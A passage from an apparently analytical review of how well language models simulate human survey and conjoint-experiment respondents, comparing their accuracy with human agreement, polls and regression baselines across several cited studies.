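The last column gives the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) introduced in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. When the levels vary independently, it is the difference between two marginal means:

AMCE(a compared with b) = MM(a) − MM(b)

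The counts are invented, but the two effects are the ones Bechtel and Scheve found. They also found that raising an agreement's cost from 0.5% of GDP to 1% reduced its chance of being picked by 10 percentage points, and raising it to 2% reduced that chance by about 25. So increasing participation from 20 countries to 80 would make up for most of the effect of raising the cost from 0.5% to 1%. People preferred low sanctions to none, but medium sanctions reduced support by 2 points and high sanctions by 5.

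A marginal mean of 57% is a win rate, not a level of public support. It also understates how often an agreement with 160 countries beats one with fewer. About a third of the time, an agreement with 160 countries is paired with another that also has 160, so one wins and one loses whatever people think. Against agreements with fewer countries, it must win about 60% of the time.

### Replacing the respondents with language models

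Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, tested whether language models could stand in for the people in six published conjoint studies. One was the climate agreement study. Two covered political candidates, and the others covered migration caused by climate change, immigration and housing developments. Some studies had several versions, so there were 13 setups in total.

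The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Meta's Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. None was fine-tuned. Each simulated respondent had the demographics of a real one, for example a 35-year-old, college-educated man in California with a middle income and centrist politics. The model was given the study's introduction, then the same pairs of packages that person saw. The housing pairs could not be reproduced exactly because the data do not record which packages appeared together.

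Hung and colleagues set a passing mark for each test, in most cases before they began. They ran every study at a temperature of 0.5 and four of them at 0 and 1 as well, for a total of 165 runs.

| What they compared | Passing mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often each attribute level appears in the chosen packages | Hellinger distance below 0.3 and correlation above 0.7 | All five models passed in all 13 setups |
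| Which full packages were chosen | No more different than chance would produce | 121 of 165 runs failed |
| Each person's choices | F1 score above 0.7 | No model passed in any setup tested |
| Direction of the AMCEs | Same sign for over 70% of levels | Usually passed or came close |
| Pattern of the AMCEs | Correlation above 0.7 | Strong for climate agreements and immigration, weak for some other studies |
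| Size of the AMCEs | Typical error below 5 points, and over 70% of estimates inside the human 95% confidence intervals | Often failed the first mark and rarely met the second |
| Stability across models | Differences no larger than ordinary sampling error | Many estimates failed |

### A test that a coin flip could pass

The perfect result in the first row is much less impressive than it looks. In the example with 450 pairs, 28% of the agreements people chose had 20 countries, 34% had 80 and 38% had 160. Choosing by coin flip would give about 33% for each number of countries. The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common, and between the coin flips and people's choices it would be only 0.04. Even a model that always chose the agreement with more countries would score about 0.17, well below the limit of 0.3.

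The correlation has a similar problem. Each of the five cost levels appears in about 20% of agreements, and each of the three participation levels in about 33%. The chosen agreements reflect these differences, so the human and simulated shares tend to be correlated regardless of how the model chooses. Hung and colleagues compared marginal means, which adjust for how often each level appeared, and found weak correlations in several studies.

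### Whole packages and individual choices

The test of full packages checks whether the models chose the same combinations as people. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much the attributes of the packages a model chose would have to change to match those people chose. All five models failed the test for climate agreements, immigration and housing but passed it for climate migration.

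Candidate studies account for 120 of the 165 runs, so we can learn little about policy choices from the overall failure rate of 73%. The passes are also hard to interpret, because the test can easily miss a real difference when many packages appear only once. In one candidate study almost every chosen package was unique, and in the climate migration study nearly half of the distinct packages appeared only once. The climate agreement study gives the clearest result because each distinct package appeared about 12 times on average. In that study, the models' choices clearly differed from people's.

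When people choose the two options about equally often, the F1 score for individual choices is close to the share of choices a model matches. No model reached an F1 score of 0.7 in any study where the researchers could calculate one, which they could not do for housing. This is consistent with the Chilean replay, in which untuned models matched 53–61% of choices.

But 0.7 is hard to reach, because people are not very consistent in conjoint experiments. For *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) reran eight studies with new American respondents, including all six that Hung and colleagues used. They repeated the first question a few moments later with the positions of the two packages swapped. People made the same choice only 77% of the time on average, and between 73% and 81% of the time in each study.

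Average consistency was 77%, so by the same reasoning as for the French and Brazilian volunteers, the best possible score is between 77% and 87%. A model that scored 65% would therefore have failed the test despite capturing a substantial part of what was predictable.

### The right direction but the wrong size

The models did best at predicting which attribute levels make a package more or less popular. For climate agreements and immigration, the direction and overall pattern of the predicted effects closely matched the human results. But the predicted effect sizes were often wrong, and climate agreements and housing were among the worst cases. The errors for immigration were smaller and more consistent, though still above the 5-point limit.

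Five points is a large error in this field. Hung and colleagues chose five points as the limit because it was the median AMCE in a review of 15 highly cited conjoint experiments, so a model with a typical error of five points could be off by as much as the size of an ordinary effect.

Errors in size matter because conjoint experiments are meant to measure trade-offs. Suppose a model correctly predicts that having 80 countries take part instead of 20 adds 9 points, but predicts that doubling the cost from 0.5% to 1% of GDP subtracts 20 points instead of 10. The model gets both signs right, but a negotiator who relied on it would conclude that wider participation makes up for less than half of the drop caused by the higher cost, when it actually makes up for nearly all of it.

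The confidence interval test is stricter for larger studies. With 34,000 choices, the margin of error for the effect of 80 countries instead of 20 is only about one point, so a prediction two points off would fail. The 5-point limit doesn't depend on the number of respondents, so results under that test are better evidence that the models got the effect sizes wrong.

Some of the gap could come from people's inconsistency. Clayton and colleagues show that if people accidentally give the opposite of their real preference with probability τ, the measured effect shrinks:

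measured AMCE = real AMCE × (1 − 2τ)

Average consistency of 77% implies that τ is about 0.13, so measured effects are about 73% of their real size. Corrected for this, the 9-point effect of wider participation would be about 12 points, and the 25-point effect of high costs about 34. If a model predicted people's underlying preferences perfectly, its predicted effects would therefore look too large compared with the measured ones. This could explain predicted effects that are too large, but not ones that are too small or in the wrong order.

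The AMCEs that Clayton and colleagues measured in new human samples had a median correlation of 0.9 with the originally published ones, which is a high standard for the models to meet. The models had particular trouble reaching a high correlation for the American version of the climate migration study and for one of the candidate studies.

The missing pairs only partly explain the housing results. An AMCE averages over the competing packages, so pairing the packages differently at random should leave the effects about the same. If the researchers did that, the large errors in the size of the effects need another explanation.

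### Subgroups and differences between models

Governments often want to know whether a change would please one group and annoy another. In the climate study, including 160 countries instead of 20 raised an agreement's chances of being chosen by 20 percentage points among people who strongly supported climate cooperation in general, but by only 9 points among those who didn't.

Subgroup AMCEs are easy to misread because they depend on the baseline, as Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019) show in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*. Suppose the marginal means for agreements with 20, 80 and 160 countries are 40%, 50% and 60% in one group, and 45%, 50% and 55% in another. Both groups choose agreements with 80 countries half of the time. If the baseline is 20 countries, the AMCE for 80 countries is 10 points in the first group and 5 in the second, so the first group seems to like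 80 countries more. If the baseline is 160, the AMCEs are −10 and −5 points, so the first group seems to like 80 countries less. Leeper and colleagues recommend comparing marginal means instead.

Hung and colleagues tested both measures, and the models generally did worse on subgroups than on the whole sample. They often got the direction of an effect right, but their estimates of its size were less reliable. The models again did worst on housing. The researchers compared groups such as renters and homeowners separately for affordable and market-rate housing, and the median correlation between the simulated and human effects was below zero. Human results for small subgroups are noisy too, so even a second group of people would match them less closely than it would match the overall results. But with a negative median correlation, the models were essentially no use for predicting how these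 groups differed.

The results also depended on which model the researchers used, and no model was consistently the best. For each attribute level, Hung and colleagues divided the variation between models by the typical sampling error of a single estimate. Many of these ratios were above 1, so switching models often changed the estimate by more than sampling error would. Changing the temperature usually had much less effect.

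This disagreement is a problem for researchers who have no human data to help them choose between models. It is less convincing as evidence that language models disagree in general, because one of the models compared had only 3 billion parameters. Two stronger models might agree much more closely.

### Had the models already seen the results?

All six studies appeared between 2013 and 2022. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, so they could include the published findings. The same is probably true of the other models. When a model correctly predicts that higher costs make climate agreements less popular, it may be reproducing the published result instead of inferring how people would react.

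Hung and colleagues argue that this contamination strengthens their conclusion. Memorized results should bring a model's answers closer to the human ones, yet the models still failed many tests. They therefore treat the models' performance on overall results as an upper bound on performance in a new study.

This argument is strongest for the direction of effects. A model could learn from an article's abstract that people dislike costly agreements, but not what a particular German respondent chose in the third question. Contamination therefore probably did little to raise the scores for predicting individual choices, and these scores may be a fair estimate of how the models would do on new questions.

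Contamination may not have helped much with the overall results either. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses to 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and accuracy remained high for unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* similarly reports that predictions were more accurate for papers from 2024 than from any other year, although some of those papers may have circulated as drafts before the cutoff. Both studies show that models can predict experimental results they have not seen, though neither study replayed conjoint choices.

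### What the cheaper models leave untested

Even if contamination inflated the scores, the upper bound applies only to these five models and the way the researchers used them. Hung and colleagues chose affordable models and dropped a plan to test Gemini 2.5 Pro, because models that reason before answering cost more and take longer. They also suggest that such models might work through a problem logically instead of reacting quickly as people do. When they released the study in September 2026, all five models were well behind the best available. A stronger model could do better on a new conjoint experiment than GPT-4o did on an old one.

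There is some evidence that reasoning helps. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 predicted people's choices about home heating with the highest average accuracy, 77%, but the paper describes the models' accuracy as too low for practical use. Newer models will not necessarily solve the subgroup problem, since GPT-6.1 Sol gave especially uniform answers within each party in the surveys that Bang and colleagues simulated.

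Hung and colleagues suggest running a simulation alongside a new conjoint experiment, before the experiment's results become public. This would prevent contamination, and cost need not rule out the strongest models. About 2,000 choices would be enough to measure matched agreement to within roughly two percentage points, if the choices were independent. Measuring the size of each effect would take many more.

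## Is a model a better guide to someone's choice than another person is?

The Chilean replay used only small open models and didn't measure how well one participant's choice predicts another's. Abdel Haq and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and measured how often people's choices matched each other, although with life stories instead of policy proposals. They showed the same pairs of stories to the model and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice matched a person's choice 66–68% of the time, compared with 61% for another person's choice.

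### Choosing between two lives

Each story is a short biography of a fictional person. One is about Mia, a folk musician from Tennessee who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. A research assistant wrote 28 such stories, half about women and half about men. The researchers then randomised some of the details, much as in a conjoint experiment:

- The age at death was between 60 and 90.
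- The household income was within a third of a typical figure for the person's occupation.
- The year of death was between 2000 and 2019.
- In a quarter of the pairs, one story included a sentence about hardship at work.
- In a quarter of the pairs, one story included a sentence about good health.

The two people in each pair were the same sex, and their typical incomes differed by no more than a factor of five. This produced 21,270 distinct pairs.

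Chandra et al. (2025), in *Living Large or Long*, registered the human survey as a way to estimate how much money people would give up to live an extra year. Participants came from Prolific, an online survey platform, and each chose one policy proposal from each of six pairs. About four weeks later, many of them answered six more, including one pair they had already seen. After excluding people who rushed or failed checks for AI use, the researchers had 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, whom they weighted to match American adults by age, gender, race, education and income.

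GPT-5.4 had almost no information about the people whose choices it was predicting. The prompt described the model only as an adult American, then gave it the survey's instructions and the two stories, labelled A and B. In the direct version, the researchers wrote the start of the answer and left the model to supply only the letter. In the reasoned version, the model could reason before choosing. The researchers sent each pair in a separate request, at the default temperature of 1. The human results were still unpublished, so they couldn't have been in the model's training data.

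### Closer than a second person

The study reports correlations. People chose each story about half the time, so a correlation r converts to matched agreement as (1 + r) / 2.

| Prediction of a person's choice | Correlation | Matched agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 0.217 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 0.326 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoned | 0.356 | 68% |
| The same person's choice four weeks later | 0.489 | 74% |

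The figure for another person is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57–65%. GPT-5.4 is therefore probably a better guide than another person, but its lead could be much smaller or larger than five to seven points.

Beating a second person is easier than it sounds. In the earlier example where 70% of people preferred A, always picking A was enough to do it. If p is the share of people on the majority side, the majority predictor's lead over a second person is:

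p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

This difference is positive for any majority short of 100%, so a predictor that only knows the majority view also passes on other splits. A model can pass without identifying the majority view every time. On a 70–30 pair, a second person sides with the majority 70% of the time, so the model only needs to do so more often than that.

*Whose Values?* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that researchers fine-tuned on people's consensus ratings of the values expressed in social media posts. The model learned the group's view and nothing about individual raters, yet people agreed with it more than with a random other person.

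The predictions of all eight versions of OpenAI's models that Abdel Haq and colleagues tested also correlated more strongly with people's choices than a second person's choices did. Even GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, matched about 63% of choices, although its lead over a second person is well within the margin of error.

### What would a majority predictor have scored?

The original sample made 31,272 choices across 21,270 pairs, so most pairs had only one or two answers, too few to count the majority for each pair directly. But the rate at which people agree with each other limits how large the majorities can be on average. If every pair had the same split, an agreement rate of 61% would mean that 73% of people chose the more popular story. If the splits varied but the agreement rate were still 61%, always predicting the more popular story would be right less than 73% of the time.

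Abdel Haq and colleagues use a model that separates real disagreement from careless or uncertain answers. People's inconsistency over four weeks implies that they answered at random about 30% of the time. After removing that noise, the researchers estimate that 80% of people truly prefer one story in a typical pair and 20% prefer the other. The noise reduces the observed split to 71–29.

A perfect majority predictor would therefore score about 71%, three to five points more than GPT-5.4. This estimate depends on the human agreement rate, and putting the ends of that rate's confidence interval into the study's formulas gives a range of about 66–75%. GPT-5.4 may have done as well as a perfect majority predictor, but there is no sign that it did better.

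The study estimates that GPT-5.4 correctly inferred the majority's true preference 86% of the time for direct choices and 92% for reasoned ones, not counting lucky guesses. It assumes that when GPT-5.4 fails to infer the preference, it guesses at random and is right half the time. With those guesses included, and allowing for randomness in its answers, GPT-5.4 would have sided with the majority in about 89% of pairs for direct choices and 93% for reasoned ones. This calculation assumes that its mistakes were equally common on close and lopsided pairs. If it mostly failed on close pairs, where a mistake matters less, it may have sided with the majority less often.

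A popularity baseline for this data would need to learn from other pairs. The researchers fitted a regression to people's choices, with a separate level of appeal for each of the 28 stories and effects for the randomised details. It explained 20% of the variation in those choices. Two people's choices correlate at 0.217, so even knowing exactly how popular each story was in each pair would explain only about 22%. A regression that explains 20% should predict roughly 68–70% of choices, probably matching or slightly beating GPT-5.4.

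That is still an impressive result for GPT-5.4, because it learned from none of the survey's choices, while the regression learned from almost 30,000. In Chile, the best untuned model scored 6.5 points below the popularity baseline. GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model than that one, but preferences about whole lives may also be easier to infer from ordinary writing than priorities among Chilean policies in 2019.

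### How many people is the model worth?

A majority vote of several people is a harder benchmark for a model than one person's choice, because individual quirks partly cancel out. Given the study's estimates of noise and disagreement, the majority vote of five other people would match a respondent's choice about 66% of the time, and the majority vote of nine would match it about 68%. GPT-5.4's direct choices were about as informative as a vote of five people, and its reasoned choices were about as informative as a vote of nine. Similarly, *Whose Values?* reports that people agreed with its fine-tuned model about as much as with the average rating of eight or more other people.

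Researchers can also make a model look better by comparing it with a majority while comparing each person with other individuals. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that, in text labeling, replacing individual human labels with a majority vote of three people raised agreement with language models by 0.08 on average, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

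In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and a language model judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Two people agreed 56% of the time, while the model agreed with the human majority 72% of the time. But on average, only 65% of people were in the majority. If the model was equally accurate for large and small majorities, it would have agreed with an individual about 57% of the time (0.72 × 0.65 + 0.28 × 0.35), which is one percentage point more often than another person did, rather than 16.

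In properly run tests, language models don't always agree with people as well as other people do. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, took groups of three human answers and replaced one with a language model's. A model passed if agreement within the group fell by no more than a small margin. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets, with tasks such as judging summaries, facial expressions and persuasiveness. With each model's best prompt, the models passed in 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Every model passed on some datasets, and none passed on others.

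Omar and colleagues ran a simulation in which the human answers came from a larger and a smaller group with different views. A model that followed only the larger group often passed the test. On a consultation website whose users are mostly left-wing, a model could therefore pass by predicting left-wing choices for everyone. Omar and colleagues recommend running the test separately within each group if the model is supposed to represent them all.

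They also warn that passing means little when people hardly agree with one another, and recommend an agreement score of at least 0.2. The life stories barely meet this standard, since 61% agreement on choices between two equally popular options gives a score of about 0.22.

### The value of a longer life

Abdel Haq and colleagues also compared how much people and GPT-5.4 cared about each detail. As in conjoint experiments, random answers weaken the measured effects, and people's answers were more random than the model's. The researchers therefore divided each effect by the effect of income, which cancels out the noise:

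value of an attribute = effect of the attribute / effect of (log) income

For example, GPT-5.4's direct choices responded 1.84 times as strongly to longevity as people's did, and 1.27 times as strongly to income. Its choices therefore gave longevity about 1.45 times as much weight relative to income as people's did. The table shows the percentage differences from the human values, with approximate 95% confidence intervals.

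| Attribute | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| Longevity | +44% (−2 to +91) | +126% (+39 to +214) |
| Hardship at work | −32% (−66 to +3) | +75% (−19 to +169) |

The human estimates for good health and year of birth were too imprecise for a useful comparison.

The researchers emphasise that, for the direct choices, they could not reject the hypothesis that GPT-5.4 and people valued longevity equally. But the intervals are wide enough that GPT-5.4 could also have valued it almost twice as highly as people did. A health agency that used the model's estimate to decide how much to spend on extending lives could spend far too much.

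The model did better on the stories as a whole, apart from the randomised details. The researchers estimated how much each of the 28 stories was worth in income compared with the average story. Estimates from the model's direct choices matched the human ones well (R² = 0.84) and were on the same scale (slope = 1.00). Estimates from its reasoned choices matched less well (R² = 0.58, slope = 1.28).

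Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting people's choices but worse at estimating what they value. Matched agreement can also be a poor guide to values in weaker models. GPT-4o mini scored at least as well as a second person on that measure, but it gave longevity 72% less weight than people did.

### Does it know this person?

The main experiment couldn't test whether GPT-5.4 can predict how one person's preferences differ from another's, because it used the same description for everyone. If two people saw the same pair, any difference between the model's predictions for them was random. The results support the claim that GPT-5.4 is good at inferring which lives Americans commonly prefer, but Abdel Haq and colleagues say their study can't establish whether a model can reveal a specific person's preferences.

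Knowing each person's lasting preferences could have made predictions more accurate. If people were equally inconsistent on every pair of proposals, predictions based on those preferences would be right about 85% of the time, compared with 71% for predictions based only on the majority's preferences.

In a follow-up, the researchers told GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In another version, they also gave it the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes, such as how important a long life was to them and whether they would work extra for more pay.

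| Information about the person | Direct | Reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 67.8% |
| Demographics | 66.5% | 68.0% |
| Demographics and attitudes | 67.8% | 66.6% |

Including the attitudes made the direct version slightly more accurate and the reasoned version less accurate by about as much. GPT-5.4 did use the information, since 14–20% of its choices changed when it was given a description, compared with 6–8% when the researchers only repeated the request. But the changes were wrong about as often as they were right. The attitudes seem relevant to choices between long, comfortable and difficult lives, but they may be of little help in predicting how someone weighs two detailed stories.

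Much longer descriptions haven't solved the problem either. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict their responses in 19 new studies. On a scale where random answers scored 0.629 and perfect predictions would score 1, the model scored 0.748 with those answers, 0.746 with demographics alone, and 0.734 with no personal information.

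Peng and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted who would give higher or lower answers to the same question, which a predictor that always gives the majority answer can't do. The average correlation was 0.145 when the model had only demographics and 0.197 when it had the full set of answers, so the extra information helped it distinguish between people, but only a little.

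## Forecasting the share of the public that supports a policy

A government considering a carbon tax usually wants to know what percentage of the country supports it, not how any particular person would answer. National polls estimate that percentage using respondents who are meant to represent the whole country, unlike the volunteers on the Brazilian, French and Chilean websites.

Polls also provide a benchmark for a model's errors. If a country is evenly split on a yes/no question, the percentage answering yes in a random sample has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 people, 5 points with 100 and 9 points with 30. Real polls have somewhat larger errors because some kinds of people are harder to reach.

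### Two ways to forecast a poll

Researchers can forecast a poll with a language model either by simulating many people and counting their answers or by asking the model directly what percentage of a group would give each answer. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared the two methods. The table shows shortened, reworded versions of the paper's prompts, with the blanks in italics.

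| Part | Simulated individual | Direct distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Whose opinion | One randomly chosen person from among *white*, *conservative* *men* in the US | All *white*, *conservative* *men* in the US |
| Question | Where does this person stand on *the proposal*, from 1 (*oppose*) to 4 (*support*)? | How do this group's opinions on *the proposal* spread out over the same scale? |
| Answer | A one-sentence reason, then one number | The percentage choosing each number, adding up to 100 |
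| Requests per group and question | 20 | 1 |

Gong and colleagues tried four versions of the direct prompt. Some asked for a one-sentence reason first, and some included a reminder that the distribution need not be symmetrical or include every option. Neither addition made much difference. Asking for a reason brought the predicted distributions very slightly closer to the real ones, and the reminder made the predicted average answer slightly less accurate.

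### Testing both methods on 84 policy questions

The real answers came from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. Gong and colleagues chose 84 questions on subjects from healthcare to foreign policy, each with two, four or five possible answers. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology (five categories), gender (two) and race (white or non-white), which gave 1,680 combinations of group and question. The model was GPT-4o mini.

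Their main error measure is the normalised earth mover's distance, which runs from 0 to 1. It depends on how many of the predicted answers would have to move to match the real distribution, and how far. For a yes/no question, it equals the error in the predicted share, so predicting 60% support when the real figure is 51% gives 0.09. On a four-point question, putting 10% of people at the opposite end of the scale from their real answer gives 0.10, while putting them one step away gives about 0.03.

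The direct method's average distance was 0.090, equivalent to an error of 9 percentage points on a yes/no question. But the study also gives the average error in the mean answer as 0.147, supposedly also on a 0–1 scale. They can't both be right, because shifting the mean by 0.147 requires a distance of at least 0.147. Some of the study's standard deviations also differ by more than is possible on a 0–1 scale, so the researchers may have calculated the means and standard deviations in steps on the answer scale. If so, 9 points is the better estimate.

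Simulating individuals did much worse than the direct method. Its average distance from the real distribution was 0.107 higher, at about 0.20, and the direct method was closer in 77% of the 1,680 combinations. This was mainly because all 20 simulated people often gave the same answer. The direct method's distributions were slightly too spread out, so simulation did better in some cases where nearly everyone in a group agreed.

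The comparison was somewhat unfair to simulation, which used only 20 simulated people per group. Even 20 real people from an evenly split group would give a percentage that was off by about 9 points on average. More simulated answers would have reduced this random error, but would not have helped much where the first 20 were identical. The 20 simulated people in each group also shared one three-part description, so their answers could differ only because of randomness in the model's output. Descriptions that included jobs, religions and home towns might have produced more variety.

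GPT-4o mini's training data could also have included some of the results, since the survey data came out in March 2023 and the training data run to October 2023. Gong and colleagues consider it unlikely that the training data included results for these particular groups, but they can't rule it out. The study shows that asking the model for a distribution works better than simulating individuals in this way, but it doesn't compare the model with a simple alternative, such as older polls on the same issues.

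### Which groups and topics were harder

Predictions were least accurate for conservatives. After accounting for differences between questions, the average distance was 0.015–0.016 higher for conservative and very conservative groups than for moderates, or about one and a half percentage points on a yes/no question. Liberal groups' difference from moderates was close to zero. Gong and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between men and women or between white and non-white groups.

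The evidence on topics is less direct, because the study doesn't report an average error for each topic. The researchers converted the wording of each question into 100 numbers that represent its meaning, used a regression to find which numbers went with larger or smaller errors, and checked which topics those numbers were associated with. The results suggest that GPT-4o mini did better than average on abortion and on attitudes to race and gender. But the numbers are only loosely associated with those topics, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.48, and the results for some topics conflict. Of two numbers associated with questions about the war in Ukraine, one went with larger errors and the other with smaller ones.

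The regression may be more useful for deciding when to trust a forecast. Using only the question's wording and the group's description, it explained 53% of the variation in the direct method's errors on questions not used to fit it. A pollster could spend money on interviews where the regression predicts a large error. For simulated individuals, the regression predicted errors less accurately than assuming the same error everywhere.

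However, it explained only 27% of the variation in errors in the average answer on those new questions, compared with 47% on the questions it had learned from. Someone who wants to know whether a policy is popular probably cares most about the average answer.

### How errors about groups can cancel out

Gong and colleagues tested predictions for groups and leave national estimates to future work. To get a national figure, a pollster would multiply the predicted support in each group by the group's share of the population and add up the results. This can hide large errors, as in this invented example:

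| Group | Share of population | Real support | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 30% | 80% | 90% |
| Moderates | 35% | 60% | 60% |
| Conservatives | 35% | 30% | 20% |
| Whole country | 100% | 55.5% | 55% |

The national forecast is off by only half a point, even though the model predicts a 70-point gap between liberals and conservatives and the actual gap is 50. A government that judged the model only by its national forecast would think it was excellent, trust its forecasts for each group, and badly overestimate how much the policy divides people.

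### Pew's digital twins

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality polls. A digital twin is a simulated respondent that stands in for a real person, based on that person's profile information. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

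The finding about Republicans fits the larger errors for conservatives in the Cooperative Election Study test. That test could not have revealed a problem specific to Black adults, because it grouped together everyone who wasn't white.

Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, describes how the digital twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. Both errors can happen when a model gives each person's most likely answer, which is the best strategy for predicting individuals but distorts the totals. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy. If party is the only useful information, the model predicts that every Democrat and no Republican supports it, and the gap grows from 20 points to 100. If the real figures are 75% and 55%, the model predicts that everyone supports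 the policy, and the gap disappears.

Pew has a stake in this question because its work depends on surveying real people, and Smith states the organisation's view that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public. But academic studies have also found the problems Pew reports. In the Chilean replay, for example, the simulated political divisions were larger than the real ones.

### Familiar questions and new ones

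Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has a similar interest, tested a digital-twin system called THESEUS. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* gives these differences from a real poll:

| Estimate | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Which party people would vote for in Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Donald Trump | 2.1 |
| Worst result on a newer or lower-profile question | 12.8 |
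| Typical result for all adults | 6.6 |
| Typical result for independents | 10.4 |
| Typical result for Republicans | 11.7 |
| Typical result for Democrats | 13.8 |

Pollsters often ask about presidential approval, so a model can learn the usual results from published polls. Forecasts would be most useful for new policy proposals, which have no polling record.

For every party, THESEUS predicted answers that were closer to an even split than the real ones, whereas Pew's digital twins exaggerated the gaps between groups. Because the errors can go in either direction, they are hard to correct without real data. The direction may differ because a simulation exaggerates differences when it gives each person's most likely answer and shrinks them when it adds too much randomness or relies too little on the person's profile.

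Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as we would expect if most of the error is systematic, because the random error with 500 people is only about 2 points. Verasight also reports that newer models, combinations of models and live news did not help. In an earlier test, it found that GPT-4o mini did better than four other OpenAI models, and better than the later o3 and GPT-5. Gong and colleagues' choice of a small, older model may therefore have mattered less than it seems.

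Bang and colleagues' results for Claude Fable 5.2 better show what a current model can do. Its unaided forecasts were as accurate as a poll of 31 respondents, which has a standard error of about 9 points on an evenly split yes/no question. With half of the same poll's results in the prompt, the equivalent standard error was about 7 points. That could be enough to tell a very popular policy from a very unpopular one, but not to tell 48% support from 53%.

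Elections let researchers test forecasts against real outcomes instead of other surveys. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic survey data with polling averages from the same day in 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for the synthetic data and 6.4 for the polls. An error in the margin is twice the error in each party's share, so the errors in share were about 4 and 3 points. With only 14 races, the difference could be due to chance. Voters' choices between parties are also probably easier to forecast than their views on an unfamiliar policy.

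### Forecasting what people think others support

Language models did better in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026), where they predicted how much support people think there is. People's estimates are often far from the real level. In a survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries, 69% were willing to give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but people thought that only 43% of others were.

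This misperception matters because people are more willing to contribute if they think others will too. A campaign that tells people the real figure may therefore work best in countries where they underestimate it most, and a model that could identify those countries would save a lot of surveying.

The researchers tested four models at a sampling temperature of zero. The shortest prompt named only the country. The fullest prompt added facts such as average age, income per person, inequality and temperature, together with the real percentage of people willing to contribute. For Argentina, for example, the fullest prompt included the fact that 62.2% of people would give 1% of their income, and the model had to predict Argentines' average estimate of that percentage.

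For comparison, Powdthavee and Geiger trained two regressions on the same facts and the real answers from 80% of the countries, then tested them on the rest. The table shows the average error in percentage points. The last column covers only the test countries, while the other two cover all 125.

| Predictor | Country name only | Name and real willingness | All the information |
|---|---|---|---|
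| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14.8 |
| Ordinary regression | – | – | 4.8 |
| Lasso (a regression that drops weak predictors) | – | – | 4.7 |

Claude did as well as the regressions without training on any of the survey's answers to this question. This is a good result, because simple methods with real data matched or beat the language models in the Chilean replay and the General Social Survey test. But GPT-4o mini and Gemini became less accurate when given the real willingness figures, because their predictions stayed too close to those figures and underestimated the misperception.

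A simpler baseline would have made the results easier to judge. People underestimated others' willingness by 28.7 points in the average country. The study's confidence interval for that average implies that subtracting 28.7 from each country's real figure would give predictions off by about 7 points. Guessing the average perceived figure for every country would probably have a similar error, judging by how much of the variation the regression explains. Claude clearly beat both rules when it had the willingness data, but not when it had only the country's name, although the rules have the advantage of knowing the true average.

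The survey results came out in early 2024, before the training data of Claude, Llama and Gemini ended. To check whether the models had memorised them, Powdthavee and Geiger gave some countries the wrong name, which hardly changed the errors. They also replaced high willingness figures with low ones and vice versa. This raised the errors of GPT-4o mini, Gemini and Llama by 1.6–5.3 points, which suggests that these models were using the numbers in the prompt. The error of Claude, the best model, rose by only 0.8 points, which is not statistically significant, so it's less clear how Claude made its predictions.

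All four models were less accurate in poorer countries and in countries where fewer people use the internet, which are often the places where good surveys are hardest to find.

The researchers also tested 24 American questions, mostly about specific climate policies such as a carbon tax, the Green New Deal and 100% renewable electricity by 2035. Again, the models had to predict how much support people thought there was. Llama's average error was 3.7 points, Claude's was 8.3 and GPT-4o mini's was 17.0. Gemini gave no predictions, probably because of a safety filter. Llama's error was small, but Claude did best across the 125 countries, so a researcher without human data would not have known which model to use.

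These results don't show that the models could have forecast support for the policies themselves. In the worldwide test, the most useful input was a real survey result from the same country on nearly the same question. A government that wants to know how many people support a new tax doesn't have such a result.

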